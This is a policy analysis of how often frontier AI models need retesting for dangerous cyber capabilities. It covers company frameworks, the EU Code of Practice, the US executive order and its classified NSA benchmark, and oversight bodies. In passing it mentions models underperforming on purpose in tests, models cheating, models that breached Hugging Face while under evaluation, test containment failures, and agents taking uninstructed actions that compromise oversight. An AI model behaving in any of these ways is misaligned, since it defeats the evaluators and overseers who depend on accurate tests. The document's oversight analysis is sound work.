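Choosing the interval between tests is difficult. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally required evaluations every three months. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round three days late because its staff were improving how they elicited the model's capabilities, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

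That was a reasonable tradeoff in 2024, since a rushed test tends to understate what a model can do. Faster progress has since made long intervals riskier. In six months, the best time horizon grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every 8 months, and 2.4-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. If tests are six months apart and a model crosses a threshold at a random moment between them, evaluators find out three months late on average, and defenders have that much less time to prepare.

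### Waiting for a change

A trigger is an event that makes a new test due. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 until February 2026, had two triggers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which compares companies' practices, Anthropic ran its full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

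In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a ninefold yearly rise in effective compute as an example of baseline progress. At that pace a fourfold rise takes

$$12\cdot\frac{\log 4}{\log 9}\approx 7.6$$

months, so the compute trigger would have come round only slightly less often than the six-month one.

Compute is easy to measure, but it covers only one of the ways in which an assessment goes out of date. Other triggers cover more of them:

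| Trigger | Why a new test may be due |
| --- | --- |
| New checkpoint | The later Mythos Preview checkpoint solved Cooling Tower, which the first had failed |
| Larger token budget | AISI's estimate of the frontier's time horizon rose from 2 to 14 hours |
| New tool or scaffold | Two weeks of scaffold work added almost ten percentage points |
| Wider access | The model's skills are the same, but less trusted people can use them |
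| Incident or near miss | The model did something that earlier tests had not revealed |

Triggers focus testing on times when something has happened, but they only work if somebody notices the event. A developer knows when it has trained a new checkpoint, but may not know that a criminal group has built a better scaffold around an old one.

Someone also has to decide how large a change should trigger a new assessment. Developers who fully assess every small update will spend most of their testing time on changes that make no difference, but if only large updates count, small ones can add up unnoticed. For example, ten updates that each lengthen a model's time horizon by 10% make it 2.6 times as long. Developers can avoid this by comparing each version with the last one they fully assessed, instead of with the version just before it.

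### Using cheap tests to call for expensive ones

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how some of the largest developers combine the two kinds of test. While a model is still in training, they track its scores on automated benchmarks, which the Forum calls leading indicators. If the scores rise as expected, they give the model a short assessment. If scores jump in a risky area, they run a deeper one. An unexpectedly low score can also lead to a deeper assessment, because the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

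Comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether the new model has a specific skill that attackers lack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. Simulating a whole attack, or measuring how much a model helps human novices, takes the most resources, and the Forum doubts that developers can do either for every model. It suggests running these studies periodically to assess the risk from AI models in general, and applying the results to representative models.

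The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests using training compute as the first signal. Developers would then compare the model with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have changed materially.

A cheap test doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful. Suppose a developer runs a test every month, and each run has a 70% chance of detecting an important change. The developer would notice the change after a little under a month on average, compared with three months if it ran a perfect test every six months.

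This calculation assumes that each monthly test has an independent chance of detecting the change, which is often false. Every month, a test capped at 2.5 million tokens will miss an improvement that appears only in longer attempts. A benchmark that models have already saturated will also keep missing improvements. The Forum also warns that standard benchmarks may not detect new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer. Developers therefore still need a deadline for the deep assessment, even if the monthly tests have detected no change.

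### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced ones. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its chapter on safety and security combines a calendar, triggers and a two-level scheme:

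| Measure | What signatories agree to do |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 | Run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, and move to a full assessment when the results call for it |
| 1.3 | Review their own safety framework at least every 12 months |
| 4.1 | Leave a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment |
| 7.2 | List the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold |
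| 7.6 | Update a model's report when those reasons are materially undermined, and at least every six months for their most capable models on the market |

Signatories choose and justify their own trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it runs) or "affordances" (what the model's tools and permissions let it do). The Code sets no minimum frequency for the lighter tests.

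Measure 7.6 is stricter because an updated report must draw on a full risk assessment, although signatories may reuse the parts that are still valid. The listed grounds for an update include further training, new tools, more inference compute, changed use, serious incidents or near misses, better evaluation methods, and other evidence that the old assessment was wrong. The list covers most of the reasons AISI and others have found for retesting an unchanged model.

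If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before offering the changed version. If something else makes a new assessment necessary, such as a new scaffold built by outsiders, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

Signatories can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one already judged safe. Under the first exception, a developer might argue that a model with the same parameters and tools has not changed, even though attackers can now get much more out of it. The general duty to update the report should still apply in that case, but it has no fixed deadline and depends on the developer knowing about the improvement.

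Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which develop some of the open-weight models that evaluators most need to follow, are not on the list. The EU's powers to enforce the AI Act are separate from the Code.

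### What the companies have promised

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Each report covers all of the company's public models and explains its threat models, test results, safeguards and reasons for continuing. Anthropic doesn't necessarily rerun every test for each report. In May, the company also refined its rules for updates between reports when an individual model's risks change.

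In Version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much advance detail on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Two of its first four thresholds concern different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. None of the four covers cyberattacks, although the Frontier Model Forum listed a cyberattack threshold for Anthropic as of January 2026.

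OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework uses two levels of evaluation. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests with warning levels set in advance, and "deep dives" gather further evidence through expert testing or other resource-intensive work. The framework applies to new frontier models and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. It also applies when a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, means the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

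The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "early warning" evaluations with alert thresholds that a model should hit before it reaches a dangerous level. The framework requires a new risk assessment for a later version of a released model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

According to the Forum's cyber report, these companies often test a model's cyber skills before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close as possible to release. They should keep updating their threat models and checking whether safeguards still work after release. The report sets no interval for repeating the capability tests.

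Companies used to be more specific. OpenAI's draft framework of 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's policy used a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for a sixfold one. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, tests would fall due about every 4, 8 and 10 months, respectively. These thresholds had no strong scientific basis and didn't account for much of what changes a model's abilities after training. But outsiders who knew the compute figures could have checked whether a test was overdue. Anthropic could report that it was three days late because it had a fixed deadline. Showing that a developer is late is much harder when a test is due after a "material" change.

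### Models used only inside the company

A model can do harm before its release date, which is a natural deadline for testing. The models that breached Hugging Face in July were under evaluation at the time. A thief could also steal a model's weights during training, which the Frontier Model Forum gives as a reason to assess some dangerous capabilities earlier.

The rules are less firm for internal models than for public ones. Signatories of the EU Code agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, so the lighter tests should start before release. However, the Code's clearest deadlines are for models on the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months without the six-month rule applying to it.

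GovAI reports that Anthropic's Risk Reports include an internal model when the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This saves work on minor internal versions, but Anthropic needs some evidence about a model before it can make that decision. Similarly, OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier.

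Tests that need few resources are especially useful here because a developer can run them on each major checkpoint, before employees or agents start using it widely, instead of guessing which internal models deserve a full assessment. An early checkpoint may do badly only because it hasn't been fine-tuned yet, so a low score at that stage is weak evidence of how the finished model will perform.

### How long can the next test wait?

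Evaluators can estimate a latest date from the pace of progress. Suppose the threshold lies a factor $B$ above the time horizon of a developer's best model. If that horizon doubles every $D$ months, a successor will reach the threshold after $D\log_2 B$ months. If the developer needs $L$ months to prepare its response, the next test is due within

$$D\log_2 B-L$$

months. Here $L$ includes the time to run the test and interpret it, as well as the time to build better safeguards.

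In the illustrative table below, the margins and the three-month response time are invented. The first two doubling times are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, and the third is an example of faster growth.

| Doubling time | Threshold at 4 times the horizon | Threshold at 2 times the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 13 months | 5 months |
| 4.7 months | 6.4 months | 1.7 months |
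| 2.5 months | 2 months | already half a month late |

AISI's revision halved the safe waiting time in the first column, even though neither the model nor the threshold had changed. In the middle row, testing every six months is just frequent enough if the margin is fourfold, and far too infrequent if it is twofold. The closer a model is to the threshold, the sooner it needs its next test, and a fixed interval does not account for this.

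Measure 1.1 of the EU Code already requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. These estimates can be ranges or probability distributions. A cautious developer would test by the early end of the range, because wasting some money on an early test is better than testing too late and leaving the model without adequate protection.

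The formula is sensitive to errors in the test. If evaluators underestimate the horizon by a factor of two, the real deadline comes one doubling time earlier. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and an apparent fourfold margin, this error cuts the wait from 6.4 months to 1.7. Errors of this size are realistic, since a larger token budget alone lengthened one model's horizon about sixfold in AISI's tests.

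Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that tests would identify a model's risks well before it became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly.

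The formula fails when capability jumps suddenly. Epoch AI put the later Mythos Preview checkpoint about 7 months ahead of the trend. Suppose a jump of that size occurs just after a test, with a fourfold margin and a doubling time of 4.7 months. A model would then reach the threshold after 2.4 months instead of 9.4. A test scheduled at 6.4 months would come four months too late, and the response would take another three months. No value of $D$ fixes this, because the average pace doesn't show when a jump will come. Testing every major checkpoint helps because a developer can find a jump before releasing the model.

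The margin is also hard to measure in task length, because none of the six companies in the Forum's table of cyber thresholds defines its threshold as a time horizon. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical level, for example, by developing working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at severe scale. Someone would have to judge how many hours of expert work correspond to each threshold, and different experts might give very different numbers.

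A time horizon also leaves out factors that determine risk, such as safeguards, access and the price of an attack. The formula therefore gives the latest date for a capability test, and the other triggers should be able to prompt an earlier one.

### When an inability argument expires

A developer often justifies releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. As part of a safety case, the argument has roughly these steps:

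1. An attacker would need certain skills to cause the harm.
2. The test tasks measure those skills.
3. The model failed the tasks by a clear margin.
4. The evaluators drew out about as much ability as an attacker could.

Therefore the model can't give an attacker the missing skills.

Each step can become false even if nobody made a mistake. Attackers may find a method that requires different skills, which undermines the first two steps. A new checkpoint may pass the tasks. Even if the model is unchanged, a better scaffold or cheaper tokens can undermine the fourth step. In any of these cases, the original test result is still accurate but no longer supports the conclusion.

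Measure 7.2 of the EU Code calls for developers to list the conditions under which their justification would stop holding. For an inability argument, those conditions could include a new tool, a token budget larger than the one tested, or an open-source scaffold that solves tasks the model had failed. Another could be a date, derived from the formula, after which the developer would have to retest the model or stop relying on the argument. An expiry date is useful because somebody has to notice the other conditions.

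Eventually a new test can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model has it. Just before that point, the evidence may be unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for clear proof that one had crossed the threshold. The same approach would make sense for cyber skills, where tests of the newest models often give only a lower bound on what they can do.

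A developer that can't argue that its model is incapable of causing serious harm has to argue that its safeguards work, and the evidence for that also goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards can become less effective as attackers develop new ways around them. Unlike capability tests, though, safeguard tests don't saturate as models improve. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which is already at OpenAI's highest cyber level, the developer probably learns more from retesting the safeguards than from confirming again that the model is dangerous.

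### Would frequent testing cost too much?

Frequent automated testing is mostly affordable. At AISI's average price, running each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times a month would cost about $43,000 a year. Expert time is the larger constraint, because people have to build the ranges and check the transcripts. Anthropic's late round of testing in 2024 suggests that a tight schedule can also lower the quality of the work.

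AISI has developed a tool for stopping tests early, which can reduce the cost of testing. The idea is to end a test once further attempts are unlikely to change the conclusion. The simplest version stops only when further attempts cannot change it. Suppose evaluators plan ten attempts on a cyber range and will order a deep assessment if the model succeeds at least three times. They can stop at the third success, or at the eighth failure, which makes three successes impossible. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would need only 3.3 attempts on average, which saves two-thirds of the attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would need about 8.4. Methods that accept a small risk of error can save more attempts on weak models.

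Stopping early also leaves evaluators fewer transcripts to check and gives the model fewer opportunities to escape. However, it makes the measurement less precise. Three successes in three attempts are enough to raise the alarm, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%. Early stopping therefore suits the frequent tests, which only have to show whether a closer look is needed. To measure a trend, evaluators still need the full number of attempts on a fixed set of tasks.

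Developers can also skip in-depth tests of weaker models. The Frontier Model Forum considers a new model's risk acceptable if it consistently scores below a model that was safe to release without safeguards. But this comparison relies on the older model's original assessment, which can become outdated. If evaluators cleared the older model in 2025 with a small token budget and a simple scaffold, they should retest it before using it to clear newer models.

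## Who does the monitoring, and with what powers?

A retest is only useful if evaluators can get hold of the model and somebody can act on a bad result. Few organisations can do both. The main public bodies had these powers in late 2026:

| Body | When it can see a model | Can it demand access? | Can it stop a release? | What it publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (UK) | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | No | No | Many results and methods |
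| National Security Agency (US), under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before the developer's chosen partners get it | No | Not under the order | Benchmark and threshold are classified |
| CAISI (US) | Before and after release, if the developer agrees | No | No | Very little since June 2026 |
| European Commission | Reports around release, the model itself on demand | Yes | It can have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU | A list of the models it regulates most strictly |

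### AISI has access but no veto

AISI tests unreleased models with developers' consent. The promise companies made at Bletchley Park was not legally binding, and AISI can neither demand a model nor delay its release. It gets unusually good access, including to versions with safeguards disabled. Once an open-weight model's parameters are public, AISI can test it without the developer's permission.

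AISI's influence comes largely from what it publishes. It has reported scores, token budgets and costs, as well as the router fault in Zero Energy and its own containment failure in July, so outsiders can dispute its conclusions. But the results can come late. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI announced that the model had solved Zero Energy. OpenAI may have known sooner, but the public could not consider the result before the release.

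Voluntary access also gives AISI a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. It has still published cheating rates for named models, which suggests that this hasn't stopped it from reporting unfavorable findings, though outsiders can't tell what it leaves out.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The US arrangement gives the leading role to an intelligence agency. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section deals with frontier models and covers only their cyber capabilities. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

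1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
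4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The second step is ambiguous because "such a determination" could refer to where the threshold lies, which models exceed it, or both. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review take it to mean that the director decides whether a given model qualifies. They also point out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that has traditionally set American AI standards, has only a consultative role.

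Under the order's text, the fourth step is government access for up to 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. The government could therefore see a model more than a month before ordinary users do, but a developer may offer only a week or nothing at all. News reports, such as Breaking Defense's (2026), often describe this step instead as access 30 days before publication.

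The order also specifies that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. A developer can still release a model that the NSA director designates as covered.

### How voluntary is it?

The order requires the NSA to run its benchmark whether or not companies join, but nothing in it lets agencies demand a model that isn't public. The NSA can test a released model much as any customer could, and it can download an open-weight one. To test an unreleased model under the order, it needs the developer's consent. Breaking Defense argues that companies can't opt out of the NSA's oversight because the agency must run the benchmark regardless, but this applies only to released models.

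Companies may still feel pressure to take part. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications". The government has also acted outside the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers might therefore hesitate to refuse the NSA.

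According to the same briefing, the voluntary scheme could miss something important if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The briefing adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The order also sets no schedule for retesting models and does not provide for testing them again after release, so a better scaffold or cheaper tokens would not trigger a new review. The agencies must "maintain" their benchmark, which presumably lets them update it as models saturate it.

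### What does the framework finalised in August contain?

Almost nothing about the voluntary framework is public. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline, but the official who announced this gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the tests as assessments of a model's offensive cyber capability before its wider release, which adds little to what is in the order.

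The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and model thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. So some of the companies whose models the government would test have read a version of the rules that the public cannot see. The NSA wanted access to "all" AI models at the end of August, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

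The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested documents on the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and later sued to get them. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority for it, the identity of the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case.

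On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, and says it came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

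Outsiders therefore know roughly how long the framework is and which companies saw a draft, but not whether it covers later versions of a model, whether it includes tests after release, or what happens when a developer and the NSA disagree about a result.

### CAISI and its missing reports

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, was the main American body testing models before release. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. It has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

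CAISI has no power to compel access either, so it relies on agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, the new agreements covered assessments after deployment as well as before. Developers frequently supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The terms of these agreements were closer to ongoing monitoring than anything in the order's text.

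Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* found that the Commerce Department's announcement of the agreements was no longer online on 11 May, six days after it was made. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, said White House officials had ordered the removal while they were finishing the executive order. The removal made it harder for outsiders to know what the companies had promised, though it didn't by itself cancel the agreements.

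According to unnamed people cited in the same report, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. Later events support the claim that publication was restricted. Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, and in November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that they had not resumed.

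CAISI has published some work since the June instruction. It released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI, and in October it published incident guidance jointly with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model and the guidance contains no test results, so the restriction may apply mainly to assessments of American models. The administration has not explained the restriction's scope. Officials had linked it to carrying out the order, but it did not end when the framework was finished in August.

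CAISI is also short of money and has no permanent director. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. If CAISI published its results regularly, outsiders could compare them with AISI's and more easily tell which is happening.

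OpenAI has called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. This endorsement is weak evidence of how strict CAISI is, because a company may prefer a tester it knows to an intelligence agency it doesn't. A stronger argument for a civilian tester is that CAISI could share its findings with researchers and the public. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

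### The European Commission can compel

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of these bodies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Developers that refuse face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

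The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify it when a model meets the test for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models based on their capabilities. The American threshold depends only on cyber skill, so it could in principle cover a small model with dangerous cyber skills. Applying that threshold requires testing the model, whereas a developer can calculate training compute before any test.

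Compulsory access would be most useful for retesting. If outsiders built a scaffold that made an old model much more dangerous, AISI would need the developer's cooperation to test the model without its safeguards, but the Commission could demand access. It may do so to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

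To use the power well, the Commission needs people who can build and run difficult tests. Its authority covers only the EU market, and even there it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Audits and voluntary pledges

Illinois has chosen annual audits in SB 315. Auditors generally check whether a company followed a written standard, rather than measure what its models can do. Annual visits suit compliance checks better than capability testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between July and November 2026, so an annual auditor could have missed all three releases.

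An audit can show whether a company tested each model on time, but only if the company's policy sets a fixed deadline. Since 2023, developers have adopted vaguer triggers for testing, which make it harder for an audit to show whether a test was late.

At the federal level, audits are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed with the president in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

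The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA also recommends independent external auditors. It is aimed at organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task, and a near miss as an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Shared definitions would help governments compare reports from different companies. However, reporting is voluntary, so a low number of reports could mean either that few incidents occurred or that companies did not report them.

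### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could follow a model through training, watch how employees use internal models, and read the records of failed tests. External testers who receive a finished model see only one checkpoint for a few weeks, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved were on sale.

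How much the arrangement achieves will depend on its terms, including which systems evaluators can inspect, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and what happens if they object to a release. Neither promise gives evaluators legal rights on any of these points. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that companies could still limit outside evaluators' access or stop using their evaluations altogether. That makes these evaluators less independent than ones a regulator appoints.

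Embedding evaluators in companies could also weaken the case for public testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if the largest companies set up or hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government body can apply the same test to every company, including those that have promised nothing, and can test open-weight models whose developers have no evaluators on site.

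### Should every new version go through review?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until earlier in 2026, has said the American review is for step-changes in capability, not incremental versions. He and other White House advisers have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, according to the Hindustan Times.

He has a point about the burden. If the government had spent the full 30 days on each of OpenAI's three models between July and November, it would have spent 90 days of that period reviewing one company's models. Other developers release models too, and small updates are far more common than new flagships. If reviewers have to examine every release, they may examine the dangerous models less carefully.

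Nobody can be sure whether a version is incremental until somebody tests it. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview shared a name but may have differed substantially in skill. GPT-6.2 Astra was a minor update by its version number, but it made solving Zero Energy much cheaper, and a review that skipped it would have missed that fall in the price of an attack.

The order refers to a capability threshold and doesn't say how to treat new versions. Coverage should therefore depend on whether a model crosses the threshold, not on whether it is a minor update or a large new model. It is less clear whether an improved version of an already covered model needs a new review.

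The effect of Sacks's rule depends on what he means by "review". If he means the full 30 days, the rule fits well with the two-stage schemes developers already use, since every version could still get a short test. If incremental versions would get no government test at all, the government would have to rely on developers to say which versions are incremental. Developers would have a reason to split a big improvement into several small releases.

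### Does a classified benchmark escape scrutiny?

Critics of the order object to its secrecy and to who has control. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that the benchmark is classified and that the NSA director makes the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold. Protect Democracy worries that the government could influence which models developers release and who can use them without anyone outside knowing, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence need a public explanation.

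The main objection to publication is that it would help attackers. A detailed benchmark could show them which weaknesses in real systems a model can exploit, and perhaps what the NSA knows about those systems. The White House argues that tests related to national security may contain classified information, and its spokesperson also defended keeping the unclassified parts private.

The reply is convincing for some parts of the process and weak for others:

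- **The tasks and their solutions.** Secrecy is justified here. Attackers could learn from them, and a model trained on published tasks would get a misleadingly high score. AISI also keeps its best tasks private.
- **The scores.** AISI publishes success rates without giving away how to repeat the attacks. A high score does tell criminals which model to try, but they could find this out by using the models.
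- **The threshold.** A developer that knew the exact score could tune a model to finish just below it. But the order already lets agencies share assessments with developers, so secrecy may keep the threshold from the public more than from the companies.
- **The terms and participants.** It is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the legal basis for the reviews, or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A partner's name might mark it as a target, but the selection criteria would not.

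Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders know how much to discount the Zero Energy results only because AISI disclosed the router fault. If the NSA's benchmark had a similar flaw, a model might wrongly count as covered, or a dangerous one might pass, and few people could notice.

American agencies have shown that partial disclosure is possible. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA said that AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies did not name the affected systems, but concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies warned organisations to speed up their upgrades without showing attackers where to look, but outsiders have to trust their conclusion about the threat.

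### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) accepts that parts of the process will stay classified. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She makes two proposals for adding a check within the process.

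First, the Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres do long-term research for the government, and several have worked on AI and cybersecurity. They already have secure facilities and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for federal use.

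Second, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner that describe the functions a partner performs. A hospital network or water company that the government turned down could then see why, and outsiders could check whether early access was going to the organisations that most needed it.

The second proposal costs little and reveals nothing about the benchmark, so the argument about helping attackers hardly applies to it. Liu acknowledges that the first, adding another assessor, would take time and resources, which matters when the government has a model for 30 days at most. The research centres would be independent of developers but not of the Department of Defense, which pays them and includes the NSA. They could find a technical fault like the one in Zero Energy, but they would be less able to challenge the department if it wanted a particular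 result for political reasons.

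## How do test results change what developers release?

Public bodies in Britain, the US and the EU don't approve frontier models before release, so developers usually decide for themselves how to respond to a worrying test result. Many follow a published framework. They define a capability threshold, then test the model and judge whether it has crossed the threshold. If it has, they strengthen safeguards, restrict access or delay release.

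The judgement is difficult because a test shows only the least that a model can do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $p$ that its model has crossed the threshold. Releasing a dangerous model with weak protections would do harm $H$, and restricting a harmless one would cost $C$. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If $H$ is 20 times $C$, the developer should restrict the model when the probability that it has crossed the threshold is above about 5%. Nobody has reliable figures for $H$ and $C$, but the rule explains why a developer might restrict a model that probably hasn't crossed the threshold.

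### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets (systems set up to resist attack), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

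OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical:

- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it knows only the broad goal.

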